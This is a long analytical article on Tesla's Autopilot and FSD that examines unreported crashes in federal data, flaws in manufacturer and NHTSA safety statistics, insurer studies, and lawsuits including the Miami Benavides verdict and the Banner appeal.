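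| Mesa, Arizona | A vehicle hit a Model 3 that had stopped on a freeway at 3 a.m. | System on, 0 mph |
| Batavia, Illinois | A Model Y turned left into a pickup's path | System on, 24 mph |
| Moraine, Ohio | "A sedan" hit a motorcyclist at an intersection | The car was a Tesla Model X, system on |
| Buena Vista Township, New Jersey | A Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign and hit a Honda | System on, 4 mph |
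| Vinemont, Alabama | A Model Y left the highway, hit two trees and burned | System on, 55 mph |
| Pattonsburg, Missouri | A Model Y veered off Interstate 35 into a guardrail | System on, 73 mph |
| Vineland, New Jersey | A Model Y crossed a median and slid into oncoming traffic | System on |

The public had not heard that driver assistance was on in any of these cases. In Moraine, people didn't know that a Tesla was involved. The Vineland crash is a useful test of the method because Electrek noticed it in the news while it was still missing from the federal data, and it then appeared in NHTSA's next release.

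In both the Lake Mary and Mesa crashes, a 2020 Model 3 was stopped in a live freeway lane when another vehicle hit it from behind and killed its driver. Florida troopers said they couldn't explain why the Lake Mary car had stopped. Popa (2026) wrote in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla has withheld the reasons, and that the file behind the Dutch approval of Tesla's system is also closed to the public.

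The software might have braked for something that wasn't there. It might also have done what Tesla designed it to do, since a Tesla on Autopilot slows to a stop with its flashers on if the driver ignores every warning. A driver who had fallen asleep or lost consciousness could end up stopped in a traffic lane that way. The first explanation would indicate a problem with the car's perception, and the second a problem with how it stops when the driver doesn't respond. If the crash narratives include the explanation, it is available to NHTSA but not to other drivers.

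### What a match can't show

A report that the system was engaged doesn't show that the system caused the crash.

In the Clute crash, for example, the car was going 104 mph, although Tesla's manual gives 85 mph as Autosteer's top speed. Either the driver was pressing the accelerator, or the system had been on and had switched off before the car reached that speed. Both explanations fit the police theory of a medical episode at least as well as they fit a software fault. Tesla's report would also list the system as "engaged" in the Katy crash, where the NTSB found that the driver had pushed the accelerator to the floor.

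Road departures such as Vinemont and Pattonsburg are harder to interpret. When a car using Autosteer leaves the road, the system may have failed, since its job is to keep the car in its lane. But the driver may also have cancelled Autosteer by tugging the wheel without noticing, which NHTSA's Autopilot investigation found can happen, or pulled the wheel deliberately to avoid something. The police description, that the car "veered off", fits any of these explanations.

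The matches also can't show how often these systems fail. Electrek looks for fatal crashes, because local news covers them, and it can confirm only those that newspapers describe in enough detail. The matched crashes, whether nine or twelve, do show that police and reporters can miss the systems' involvement.

Electrek objects to Tesla's selectiveness as well as its secrecy. Within days of the Katy crash, Tesla published data that helped its case, but it hasn't published equivalent data for the nine cases on Electrek's list. It was similarly selective after the Mountain View crash. Tesla's defenders could say that Katy was already a national story based on the driver's claim that the car was driving itself, and that a company may answer an accusation without releasing all its data.

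Police and prosecutors can get evidence without NHTSA's file. The Kane County State's Attorney's Office is now reviewing the Batavia crash and, unlike a reporter, can get a warrant for the video.

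## Do the makers' safety figures show that these systems prevent crashes?

The federal crash reports don't include mileage, but Tesla publishes the average distance its cars travel between crashes. By its figures, Teslas go several times farther between crashes with driver assistance on than without it. For Autopilot, most of that advantage seems to disappear once you adjust for where people use it. For FSD, a large advantage remains after the same adjustment, but nobody outside Tesla can tell how much of it comes from the software.

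### What Tesla publishes

Tesla began posting quarterly crash figures in October 2018, according to Collision Repair Mag. The last Autopilot figures seem to be for the third quarter of 2025. Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Safety Report* (2025) gives them as one crash every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one every 993,000 miles without it. Tesla put the US average at one every 702,000 miles.

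In November 2025 Tesla added a page about FSD. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* explains that critics had complained that the quarterly reports covered Autopilot, which Tesla designed for highways. The new page separates major collisions from minor ones and highways from other roads, and covers a rolling twelve months. The Verge reported that the first headline figures were about 5.1 million miles per major collision with FSD and 699,000 for the average US driver.

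Tesla has since updated the page. In February 2026 it reported 830 major collisions in 4.4 billion miles on FSD, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). By July the rate was one every 5.5 million miles, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026). The same report gives one every 2.2 million miles for Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, switched on.

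Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety data it prepared for European regulators, defines major and minor collisions. A collision is major if an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset goes off in the Tesla. It is minor if no such restraint goes off but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it.

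Tesla has revised its past safety figures at least twice. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) describes how the company changed its past reports in January 2022, merging three categories of driving into two and making other small adjustments. Tesla later stopped reporting for more than a year, and when it resumed in 2024 it edited the earlier data again, according to Electrek (2025). Revisions can be corrections, but they make it harder to compare Autopilot with itself over time, which Electrek considers the best use of the figures. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, told The Verge that he put "very little faith in these numbers" because of Tesla's past conduct.

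### Where the "US average" comes from

Tesla compares FSD with Teslas that people drive themselves and with the average US vehicle. The comparison with the average vehicle shows a larger safety advantage for FSD, but it is much weaker evidence.

Tesla calculates the average by dividing the miles that all US vehicles drive in a year by a federal sampling program's estimate of the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed. If one car is towed and the other drives away with a dent, both count. Tesla counts one of its own cars only if that car's restraints deployed, which makes the average driver look worse by comparison. Crashes that nobody reports to the police have the opposite effect, and Tesla acknowledges that such limitations could skew the average in either direction.

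The federal data also don't split crashes between highways and other roads the way Tesla does, and they don't cover the collisions Tesla counts as minor. Tesla fills both gaps with ratios from its own manually driven cars. Its US average for minor collisions, which The Verge gives as one every 229,000 miles, was therefore estimated, not measured. It equals the average number of miles between major collisions divided by about 3.05, which is also the ratio of minor to major collisions among manually driven Teslas in the European filing.

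Tesla has nevertheless used claims based on the US average in its marketing. In a 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office cited a claim of "85% less crashes", which it said relied on a revised Tesla methodology.

### How a useless system can look safe

Suppose, as an invented example, that a driver assistance system has no effect on safety. Cars crash 0.5 times per million miles on highways and 2.0 times per million miles on other roads, whether the system is on or off. Drivers prefer to use it on highways, so highways account for 95 percent of the miles driven with the system on, but only 30 percent of the miles driven with it off.

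| | Calculation | Crashes per million miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 2.0 | 0.575 | 1.74 million |
| System off | 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 2.0 | 1.55 | 645,000 |

A system that prevents no crashes could still seem to cut them by 63 percent if drivers use it mostly on highways, where crashes are less frequent per mile. Its maker could truthfully say that cars go 2.7 times as far between crashes with the system on as with it off. Comparing highway miles with highway miles and city miles with city miles avoids this error.

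Road type probably also explains why Autopilot, the simpler system, goes farther between crashes than FSD in Tesla's figures. A change in the mix of roads can also make a system look as if it is getting worse. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that roads other than highways made up 36 percent of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 report and 42 percent in its October 2026 report. At the crash rates Tesla gives for 2025, that shift would cut the distance between major collisions by about 6 percent even if the software stayed the same.

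Motorhead also found that airbag crashes with Tesla's driver assistance on had risen much faster than the miles driven. From January to September 2026 there were 414 such crashes off the highway, up 186 percent from the year before, and 536 on highways, up 160 percent. The rise needs explaining, but the count mixes Autopilot crashes with FSD crashes because the system in use is hidden in the federal file.

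### Cars, drivers and the last few seconds

Even on the same road, the groups can differ in other ways.

**Vehicle age.** The average vehicle on North American roads is 12.6 years old, and most Teslas are newer. Tesla's filing gives an idea of how much this could matter. From January to October 2025, people driving manually had a major collision about every 850,000 miles in early Teslas without active safety features, and about every 2 million miles in newer Teslas. The early cars had more than twice as many major collisions per mile, even though neither group was using FSD.

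Crash rates depend partly on who is driving. Young drivers crash more than middle-aged ones. Electrek notes that Tesla's customers tend to have higher incomes and newer cars, and that such drivers typically crash less whatever they drive.

**Severity.** A 4,000-pound car that hits a 170-pound pedestrian at 40 mph slows down by less than 2 mph, far below Tesla's threshold for a minor collision. If no restraint deployed, Tesla's figures would count the crash as neither major nor minor, even if the pedestrian died. Tesla concedes that its method has trouble detecting some crashes that appear in federal fatality data.

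Makers' figures can also leave out crashes because the car never reports them. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman expects a systematic undercount of Tesla crashes relative to the human baseline. The undercount matters less when Tesla compares two groups of its own cars, since the same gaps should affect both.

Tesla counts a crash as an FSD crash only if FSD was active within five seconds before impact, while the federal reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver sees that FSD is heading for trouble, takes the wheel and crashes six seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving, the category it compares FSD against. Tesla's window isn't unreasonable, because the longer someone has been steering, the more responsible they are for the crash. But in NHTSA's Autopilot investigation, about a fifth of the crashes that followed an accidental override happened more than five seconds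 after it.

Far more often, presumably, the driver takes over and there is no crash. The figures therefore measure the software and the person supervising it together. Tesla is open about this, and argues in its filing that regulators should judge the combination. That seems fair for a Level 2 system, but a low crash rate on FSD is weak evidence of how the software would do alone.

### The 40 percent that NHTSA cited

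The best-known figure in favor of Autopilot came from NHTSA, the federal auto safety regulator, which wrote in January 2017 that the crash rate of Teslas had fallen by almost 40 percent after Autosteer was introduced. The figure appeared in the report closing PE16-007, the investigation that followed Joshua Brown's death in Williston. Musk quoted the sentence on Twitter, and Bloomberg ran a headline declaring Autopilot vindicated.

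NHTSA used Tesla's data on 43,781 cars to compare the rate of crashes that set off an airbag before and after Tesla installed Autosteer. The rate was 1.33 crashes per million miles before installation (86 crashes in 64.8 million miles) and 0.81 after (192 crashes in 235.9 million miles). The later figure covers all miles driven after installation, whether or not Autosteer was on. NHTSA published the percentage drop but not the data.

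Quality Control Systems Corp., a small consultancy, asked NHTSA for the data in February 2017 and sued in June after receiving no decision. In July NHTSA told the firm it had refused the request because disclosure would probably harm Tesla's competitive position. A judge rejected the agency's position, and the government released the spreadsheet in November 2018, 641 days after the request. The firm used the data in *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

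For most of the cars, Tesla's data didn't include the odometer reading when Autosteer was installed, which is needed to separate the miles driven before installation from those driven after.

| What the data gave for the odometer at installation | Cars | Airbag crashes "before" | Miles "before" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact reading | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million |
| A reading some time before and another some time after | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million |
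| Only a reading some time after | 14,260 | 15 | 0 |
| Nothing | 14,791 | 3 | 0 |

(The other 135 cars had odd combinations of missing readings and hardly affect the result.)

The last two rows contain 18 crashes that NHTSA counted as happening before Autosteer, in cars for which it counted no miles before Autosteer. These crashes added to the crash total without adding any miles. In the second row, NHTSA left out the miles driven between the two readings, which were 2.6 times the "before" miles it did count. Both errors raised the calculated crash rate before Autosteer, so the more mileage was missing, the better Autosteer looked.

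For the 5,714 cars with exact readings, the crash rate rose 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This rise probably isn't the true effect of Autosteer, though critics of Tesla sometimes quote it as if it were. These cars are only 13 percent of the total, and the data leave out cars that were wrecked before Tesla released Autosteer, which makes the earlier period look safer than it was. Quality Control Systems Corp. raised this problem itself and wouldn't vouch for the data. In *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW*, a post on a specialist mailing list, the safety engineer Bishop (2019) tried to correct for the missing miles and concluded that Autosteer made little or no difference to the rate of airbag crashes.

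NHTSA had begun calling its own assessment "cursory" in 2018, before the consultancy's report. After the report came out, the agency told Autocar that it was reviewing it with interest. The first outsider who saw the spreadsheet could see the error, which is a good argument for publishing data along with a claim.

### Goodall's adjustment

Goodall's *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* uses the crash rates in Tesla's quarterly reports to estimate what they would be if people used Autopilot on the same mix of roads as they drove without it. The mix of roads comes from a study that recorded ordinary people driving the same Tesla models.

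Before the adjustment, Teslas on Autopilot crashed 43 percent less often per mile than Teslas with only active safety features on, but the adjustment reduced that difference to 10 percent. Goodall couldn't compare Teslas with the general public because Tesla hadn't made clear how severe a crash had to be to count. But he estimated that allowing for the age of Tesla owners would raise Tesla's reported crash rates by 11 percent.

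He was working from published averages and a road mix borrowed from another study, so the true figure could easily be zero or 20 percent rather than 10. His result shows that about three quarters of Autopilot's apparent advantage came from its use on highways, not that Autopilot is useless. He also used reports from 2021 and earlier, so his result doesn't cover FSD.

### Tesla's figures for each type of road

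Tesla's European filing is the best comparison available for FSD because it measures what Goodall had to estimate. For each type of road, it compares the North American crash rates of FSD and of manually driven Teslas with active safety features from January to October 2025. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, spent several months checking the data with Tesla.

| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Same, manual | Difference |
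|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Arterial (main through road) | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector (busy local road) | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Local access (minor street) | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |

Across all roads, FSD's major collision rate is 61 percent lower than manual driving's. With the same mix of roads as manual driving, it is 48 percent lower. Road type therefore accounts for about a fifth of the gap, far less than Goodall found for Autopilot. Chance doesn't explain the rest, because the comparison includes 382 major collisions on FSD and 12,668 in manual driving.

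Differences in driving conditions might explain the gap in crash rates between FSD and manual driving. Tesla says it couldn't control for traffic density, weather, time of day, or how difficult the driving was, and that its comparisons should be read as associations, not proof of cause. If people switch FSD off in a snowstorm or a confusing construction zone, the miles they then drive and any crashes count as manual driving.

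The two groups also differ in their cars. The FSD figures come only from Teslas with the latest computer, Hardware 4, while the manual group includes the wider fleet with active safety features, some of them older cars. Tesla could have matched the cars, as it did in the same filing's study of lane changes, which uses only Hardware 4 cars whose owners have turned on the FSD setting.

That study found 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes on FSD and 528 in 106 million manual ones, a rate 99 percent lower on FSD. A gap that wide suggests that the two sets of lane changes are not comparable. For instance, people who are late and weaving through traffic change lanes manually, and a lane change that starts to go wrong on FSD may be counted as manual if the driver grabs the wheel.

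To account for the whole 48 percent difference, the manual miles would have to be about twice as dangerous as the FSD miles on the same type of road, for reasons unrelated to FSD. That is a lot, but the manual miles include nearly everyone who was drunk, speeding or showing off, and two groups of manually driven Teslas already differ by more than that. It seems more likely than not that an attentive driver crashes somewhat less with FSD than without it. How much less can't be determined from the filing, so "half" is better treated as an upper guess.

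Tesla's data from Europe are too sparse to show much yet. Its test fleet there drove 793,000 miles without a collision that Tesla blamed on FSD. But manually driven European Teslas would have had only about 0.2 major collisions over that distance, so a record of zero was likely even if FSD was no safer. In July 2026 Tesla said that customers in five European countries were 5.2 times as safe on FSD, with no major collisions in 41.9 million highway kilometers, according to IT之家. By September there had been three in 65.5 million kilometers, compared with 137 in 578.1 million kilometers of manual driving, and Tesla's overall claim had fallen to 4.1 times as safe, EVwire reported. With only three crashes on FSD, its true highway advantage could be less than twofold or more than twentyfold.

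### What insurers found

Insurers have instead compared cars that have a system with similar cars that don't, counting every crash whether or not the system was on. This avoids disputes over whether the driver or the system was in control in the five seconds before a crash.

Early results looked promising. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyzes claims for American insurers, reported in a bulletin that Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, seemed to be reducing losses. The institute also found that Tesla Model S cars with Autopilot enabled had 13 percent fewer collision claims, which cover damage to the insured car, but it found no significant effect on claims for injuries or damage to other people's property.

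Later work on the 2017 to 2019 Nissan Rogue did not confirm the earlier Nissan result. It found 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other vehicles in cars with collision warning and automatic braking, but no further benefit from ProPILOT, according to CleanTechnica (2024). However, insurance claims don't record the type of road, as Automotive Dive pointed out, so crashes on residential streets could have hidden a benefit on highways.

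In 2024 Cicchino, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), added police reports, which record the type of road. BMWs with partial automation did not crash less than BMWs with only lane departure prevention. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT crashed less on limited-access highways, but they also crashed less on roads with limits of 35 mph or lower, where drivers would seldom have used the system. Because the advantage also appeared where the system was probably off, it more likely came from something else about those cars or the people who buy them.

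The institute's president called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS (2024)). That is a reasonable summary of the evidence on the cars the institute studied, but those cars are old and their systems are much simpler than FSD. Counting every crash, whether or not the system was on, also makes any benefit harder to detect. If people use a system for a fifth of their miles and it prevents a fifth of the crashes in those miles, total crashes fall by 4 percent, which a study of this size could easily miss.

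### What would settle it

The makers' figures would be more useful if each maker published miles and crashes by system, software version, type of road, weather and hour. All makers would also need to use the same definition of a crash, one that counts hitting a pedestrian even if the car barely slows down. Two improvements that Quality Control Systems Corp. suggested in 2019 would still help: recording each car's mileage when it crashes, and comparing cars that have the system with cars of the same models that never got it.

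No table of crash rates can fully correct for drivers choosing when to switch a system on, but an experiment could. Tesla could pick cars at random, offer their owners FSD for free, and compare all the crashes in that group with all the crashes among owners who got no offer. Every mile and every crash would count toward the car's group, whether the driver or FSD was steering.

Tesla has enough cars to run such a trial. It says its US fleet has over three million vehicles, which drive more than 30 billion miles a year. Suppose it put half a million cars in each group for six months, and drivers offered FSD used it for 30 percent of their miles and had half as many crashes in those miles. One would expect about 1,250 major collisions in the group without the offer and about 1,060 in the group with it, a difference too large to put down to chance. Deaths are much rarer, so a trial would have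 to be far larger or run for years to detect a difference in them.

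## Who do the courts hold responsible?

Juries have decided only a few Autopilot cases. Two California juries found for Tesla in 2023. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for the Key Largo crash and awarded about $243 million in damages against it, a verdict Tesla is appealing. Tesla has settled most of the other well-known lawsuits over deaths, often just before trial. In criminal cases, prosecutors have charged drivers.

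### What a plaintiff has to prove

The claims in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the Key Largo case, are fairly typical. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which of them a jury would hear.

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | Judge Bloom's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The design is unreasonably dangerous and was a substantial cause of the injury | Sent to the jury |
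| Failure to warn | The warnings were inadequate, and that caused the injury | Sent to the jury |
| Manufacturing defect | This particular car differed from its intended design | Dismissed, for lack of evidence |
| Negligent misrepresentation | The plaintiff relied on a false statement that the company should have known was false | Dismissed, because the victims hadn't relied on anything Tesla said |
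| Punitive damages | The company committed intentional misconduct or gross negligence | Sent to the jury |

Families have also sued Tesla for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. A design-defect claim under "strict liability" is easier in one respect, because the plaintiff must prove that the car was unreasonably dangerous but not that anyone at Tesla was careless.

Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and that the product isn't reasonably safe without it. Under either test, a plaintiff can make the argument NHTSA made about Autopilot, that a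 maker has to plan for foreseeable misuse. But Florida law requires jurors to judge a 2019 car by what was technically possible in 2019.

Tesla can be liable for a crash even if a defect wasn't the main cause. If jurors find several substantial causes, they give each party a percentage of the fault. Tesla then owes only its own percentage of the compensatory damages, the money for the victims' losses. Punitive damages are a separate punishment. To get them, plaintiffs need "clear and convincing" evidence, while their other claims only have to be more likely true than not.

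### The case against Tesla in Miami

George McGee was reaching for his phone when his Model S, on Autopilot, ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with the plaintiffs, WYSU (2025) reported. Tesla turned down a chance to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

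The victims, Benavides Leon and Angulo, were bystanders, which made the case harder for Tesla. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla has defended these cases by blaming the driver, and that this had worked when the driver sued. Benavides Leon and Angulo had done nothing wrong, and they had never accepted Tesla's terms, which can include an agreement to arbitrate.

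The plaintiffs said that Autopilot's design was defective in three ways.

The plaintiffs objected that Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for. McGee was able to use Autosteer on a rural road, although the manual ruled that out. The plaintiffs' experts testified that Cadillac's Super Cruise already could not be used outside the conditions it was designed for. One of them, Alan Moore, said that Tesla had the technology to block Autopilot on the road where McGee crashed. Tesla replied that, under industry guidance for Level 2 systems, the driver decides when and where to use them.

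They also objected to how Autopilot monitored drivers. It had repeatedly locked McGee out for inattention, and when he crashed he was one chime away from another lockout. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other main expert, thought the suspensions Tesla added in the 2023 recall would "probably" have kept him off Autopilot that day.

The plaintiffs' third complaint was that the car had detected the SUV but neither sounded an alarm nor braked. Tesla had a better answer to this one, saying that its emergency braking was for vehicles ahead in the same lane and that no 2019 car would have stopped at that speed, at night, for an SUV parked side-on. Its expert tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo to support this. Judge Bloom excluded his daylight tests, in which the cars drove at 25 mph toward the rear of a target, but allowed his night tests at about 60 mph.

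### Marketing and warnings

The plaintiffs had plenty of material on what Tesla had told the public. Tesla claimed in a video that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. It had staged parts of the video, and a car crashed during filming. Two days before the Key Largo crash, Elon Musk predicted that within about a year, having a human intervene would be less safe. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 percent) thought the car could drive itself.

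The connection to McGee is weak. There was no evidence that he had seen the video or heard Musk's statements, and he didn't think Musk had influenced his purchase. He knew the car wasn't self-driving and wouldn't stop at stop signs. But he said he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that the judge criticized the plaintiffs' lawyers for taking Musk's statements out of context, calling this "misleading" and "manipulative".

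Tesla's marketing mattered for the failure-to-warn claim. A maker has no duty to warn of an obvious danger, and Tesla argued that every licensed driver knows to watch the road. Judge Bloom instead asked whether it was obvious that drivers couldn't rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. Given what Tesla and Musk had said about the system, she thought reasonable people could disagree.

She also distinguished instructions from warnings. The messages on the car's screen told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel but didn't mention that he could kill someone if he didn't. The owner's manual did, but he never read it. In Florida that usually defeats the claim, since a better warning can't help someone who doesn't read it. But Cummings testified that the manual, which drivers had to find on the touchscreen, was hard to get to, and the judge let the jury decide whether Tesla was to blame for that.

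### The foot on the accelerator

Tesla's main defense was that McGee alone caused the crash. He was pressing the accelerator and looking at the floor. About 66 seconds before the impact, the car had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake. In its August 2025 motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla wrote that no other car would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'"

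The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee could have avoided the crash by paying attention, that people without Autopilot also run that stop sign, and that he might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot. Cummings had no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers.

But pressing the accelerator didn't switch off Autopilot's steering. Both sides agreed that McGee had pressed the pedal no more than 20 percent of the way, and that Autopilot stays engaged at that level. A driver who had to steer for himself at 62 mph might have hesitated to search the floor, and would have noticed fairly soon if he was leaving his lane. This is a reasonable account of how Autopilot could have contributed, though not proof that it did. Judge Bloom held that the plaintiffs didn't have to rule out every other possibility to get their case to a jury.

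### What the jury awarded

The jurors put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists awards against Tesla of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

The compensatory awards against Tesla cover only its 33 percent share of the victims' losses. The jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, for example, so Tesla's share is $23.1 million. The losses of both victims totaled about $129 million, and Tesla doesn't have to pay McGee's share of roughly $86 million.

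Tesla's strongest complaint about the amount is that the punitive damages are almost five times its compensatory share. It argues that Florida law caps them at three times that share, and that the Constitution limits them here to an equal amount. The possible outcomes on appeal are far apart:

| Outcome | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
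| Punitive damages capped at three times compensatory | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages equal to compensatory | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
| Judgment for Tesla | None | None | Nothing |

Tesla also called the compensatory damages excessive, and the jury did award both victims' sides more than their lawyers had requested. Tesla's proposed reduction would cut its share to about $23 million.

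### The appeal

In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which doesn't appear to have ruled as of December 2026.

Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that jurors put most of the blame on the driver. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the three-times cap, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

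*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) warns that companies will offer fewer safety technologies if they can lose $243 million for offering one but not others. It also notes that a car built to brake for objects outside its lane would sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind might hit it.

Emergency braking does prevent crashes, but the safety argument is much weaker for Autopilot's steering and cruise control. Tesla's own manual described the cruise control as a feature for "comfort and convenience", not a collision avoidance system, and insurers' studies of other makers' partial automation have found little safety benefit. Blocking Autopilot on rural roads would also not have caused any phantom braking, though it would have been somewhat inconvenient for Tesla's customers.

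A bill in Florida's legislature would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and restricted punitive damages, but it stalled in committee in March 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Its sponsor can reintroduce it.

### The Banner ruling on punitive damages

Tesla's best chance of avoiding the $200 million is probably a decision in the case of Jeremy Banner, who died when his Model 3 went under a truck in Delray Beach. His estate sued Tesla for strict liability and negligence, then asked to add punitive damages, which the trial judge allowed. According to LexBlog, he found a reasonable basis for claims that Tesla knew Autopilot was defective and allowed its use on unsuitable roads, exaggerated what the system could do, and failed to fix the problem after a similar crash.

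Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal reversed that decision in February 2025, in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*. In Florida, punitive damages against a car maker require a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". The appeals judges thought Autopilot was state of the art and met industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla didn't deserve punishment for leaving out technology that didn't exist. The estate could still pursue its ordinary claims.

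Judge Bloom declined to follow the Banner ruling four months later. She wrote that the Banner judges had ruled early in the case on a thin record, whereas she had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other makers had avoided it and that Tesla could have done so too. Tesla argues that a federal judge applying Florida law must reach the same result as a state court on essentially the same facts. It also says that the evidence that set the cases apart, such as the NTSB's report and Musk's statements, no longer did so at trial.

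The cases differ in one important way. The Banner judges thought no technology existed that could handle a truck crossing the road, but it was possible in 2019 to restrict a system to certain roads, because Cadillac did it. It is harder to say whether failing to do so is as bad as manslaughter, and the Eleventh Circuit could easily uphold the defect finding and still remove the punitive damages.

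### The trials Tesla won, and what a verdict proves

The first trial over a death linked to Autopilot ended in Riverside, California, in 2023. Micah Lee's Model 3 had left a freeway in 2019, hit a tree and caught fire. The survivors' lawyers said a manufacturing defect had made the car swerve. According to Fortune (2023), Tesla said Lee had been drinking and there was no evidence he had turned Autopilot on. The jury found for Tesla on the fourth day of deliberations. Earlier that year, a Los Angeles jury had rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, who said Autopilot had steered her Model S into a curb. Jurors told Reuters afterward that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car wasn't self-driving.

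These verdicts are consistent with the one in Miami. The Riverside jurors had to decide whether one car had malfunctioned, and may not have believed that Autopilot was on. In Miami both sides agreed that it was on to some degree, and the jurors considered whether the whole design was dangerous. Hsu was suing over her own crash, and warnings weaken a driver's claim more than a bystander's.

A verdict settles whether the plaintiffs proved their claims with the evidence the judge allowed. Jurors don't explain their verdicts, so nobody can tell from the Miami award which of the alleged defects persuaded them. The 33 percent was the jury's judgment, and another jury with the same evidence might have chosen 10 or 50. The verdict doesn't oblige Tesla to recall or redesign anything, and it concerns a 2019 car with software that Tesla has since replaced. It adds to NHTSA's findings because the jurors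 concluded that Autopilot was partly to blame after lawyers for both sides had cross-examined the witnesses.

Tesla's record of two wins and one loss is weak evidence of how courts assign responsibility, because most cases never reach a verdict and Tesla has some control over which ones do.

### What happens to the evidence when Tesla settles

| Who died | Crash | When Tesla settled |
|---|---|---|
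| Walter Huang, 38 | Mountain View, 2018 | April 2024, a day before trial |
| Jeremy Banner, 50 | Delray Beach, 2019 | July 2025 |
| Jovani Maldonado, 15 | Alameda County, California, 2019 | September 2025, a month before trial |
| Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, 31 | Contra Costa County, California, 2023 | September 2026, before trial |

Tesla kept the terms of all four settlements secret. In Huang's case, it asked the court to keep the sum private and said it had settled to "end years of litigation", according to AP News' *Tesla settles lawsuit over man's death in a crash* (2024). Tesla settled the Banner case days before the Miami trial began, Sri reported in *Tesla Settles 2019 Model 3 Autopilot Crash Lawsuit*. In June 2026, it also settled a suit over a pedestrian's death involving FSD. No jury seems to have decided another Autopilot death case since the Miami trial.

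The two most recent cases in the table would have tested Tesla's marketing more directly than the Miami trial did. A Tesla on Autopilot rear-ended the vehicle carrying Maldonado and his father. Singleton Schreiber's *Tesla Faces Fraudulent Misrepresentation and Punitive Damages for First Time*, written by the family's lawyers, reports that a California judge ruled that a jury could decide whether the Tesla driver had relied on false claims by Tesla and Musk. In Florida, Judge Bloom had dismissed a similar claim, for negligence rather than fraud, because the victims themselves hadn't relied on Tesla's statements.

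Mendoza was driving his own Model S when it hit a fire truck at about 70 mph. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed a claim that Tesla had concealed information, let a fraudulent misrepresentation claim proceed, and called the name "Autopilot" misleading. He did not decide whether Tesla had committed fraud. The same article says the ruling pushed Tesla to settle. It may have, but Tesla settled more than a year later and hasn't given that reason.

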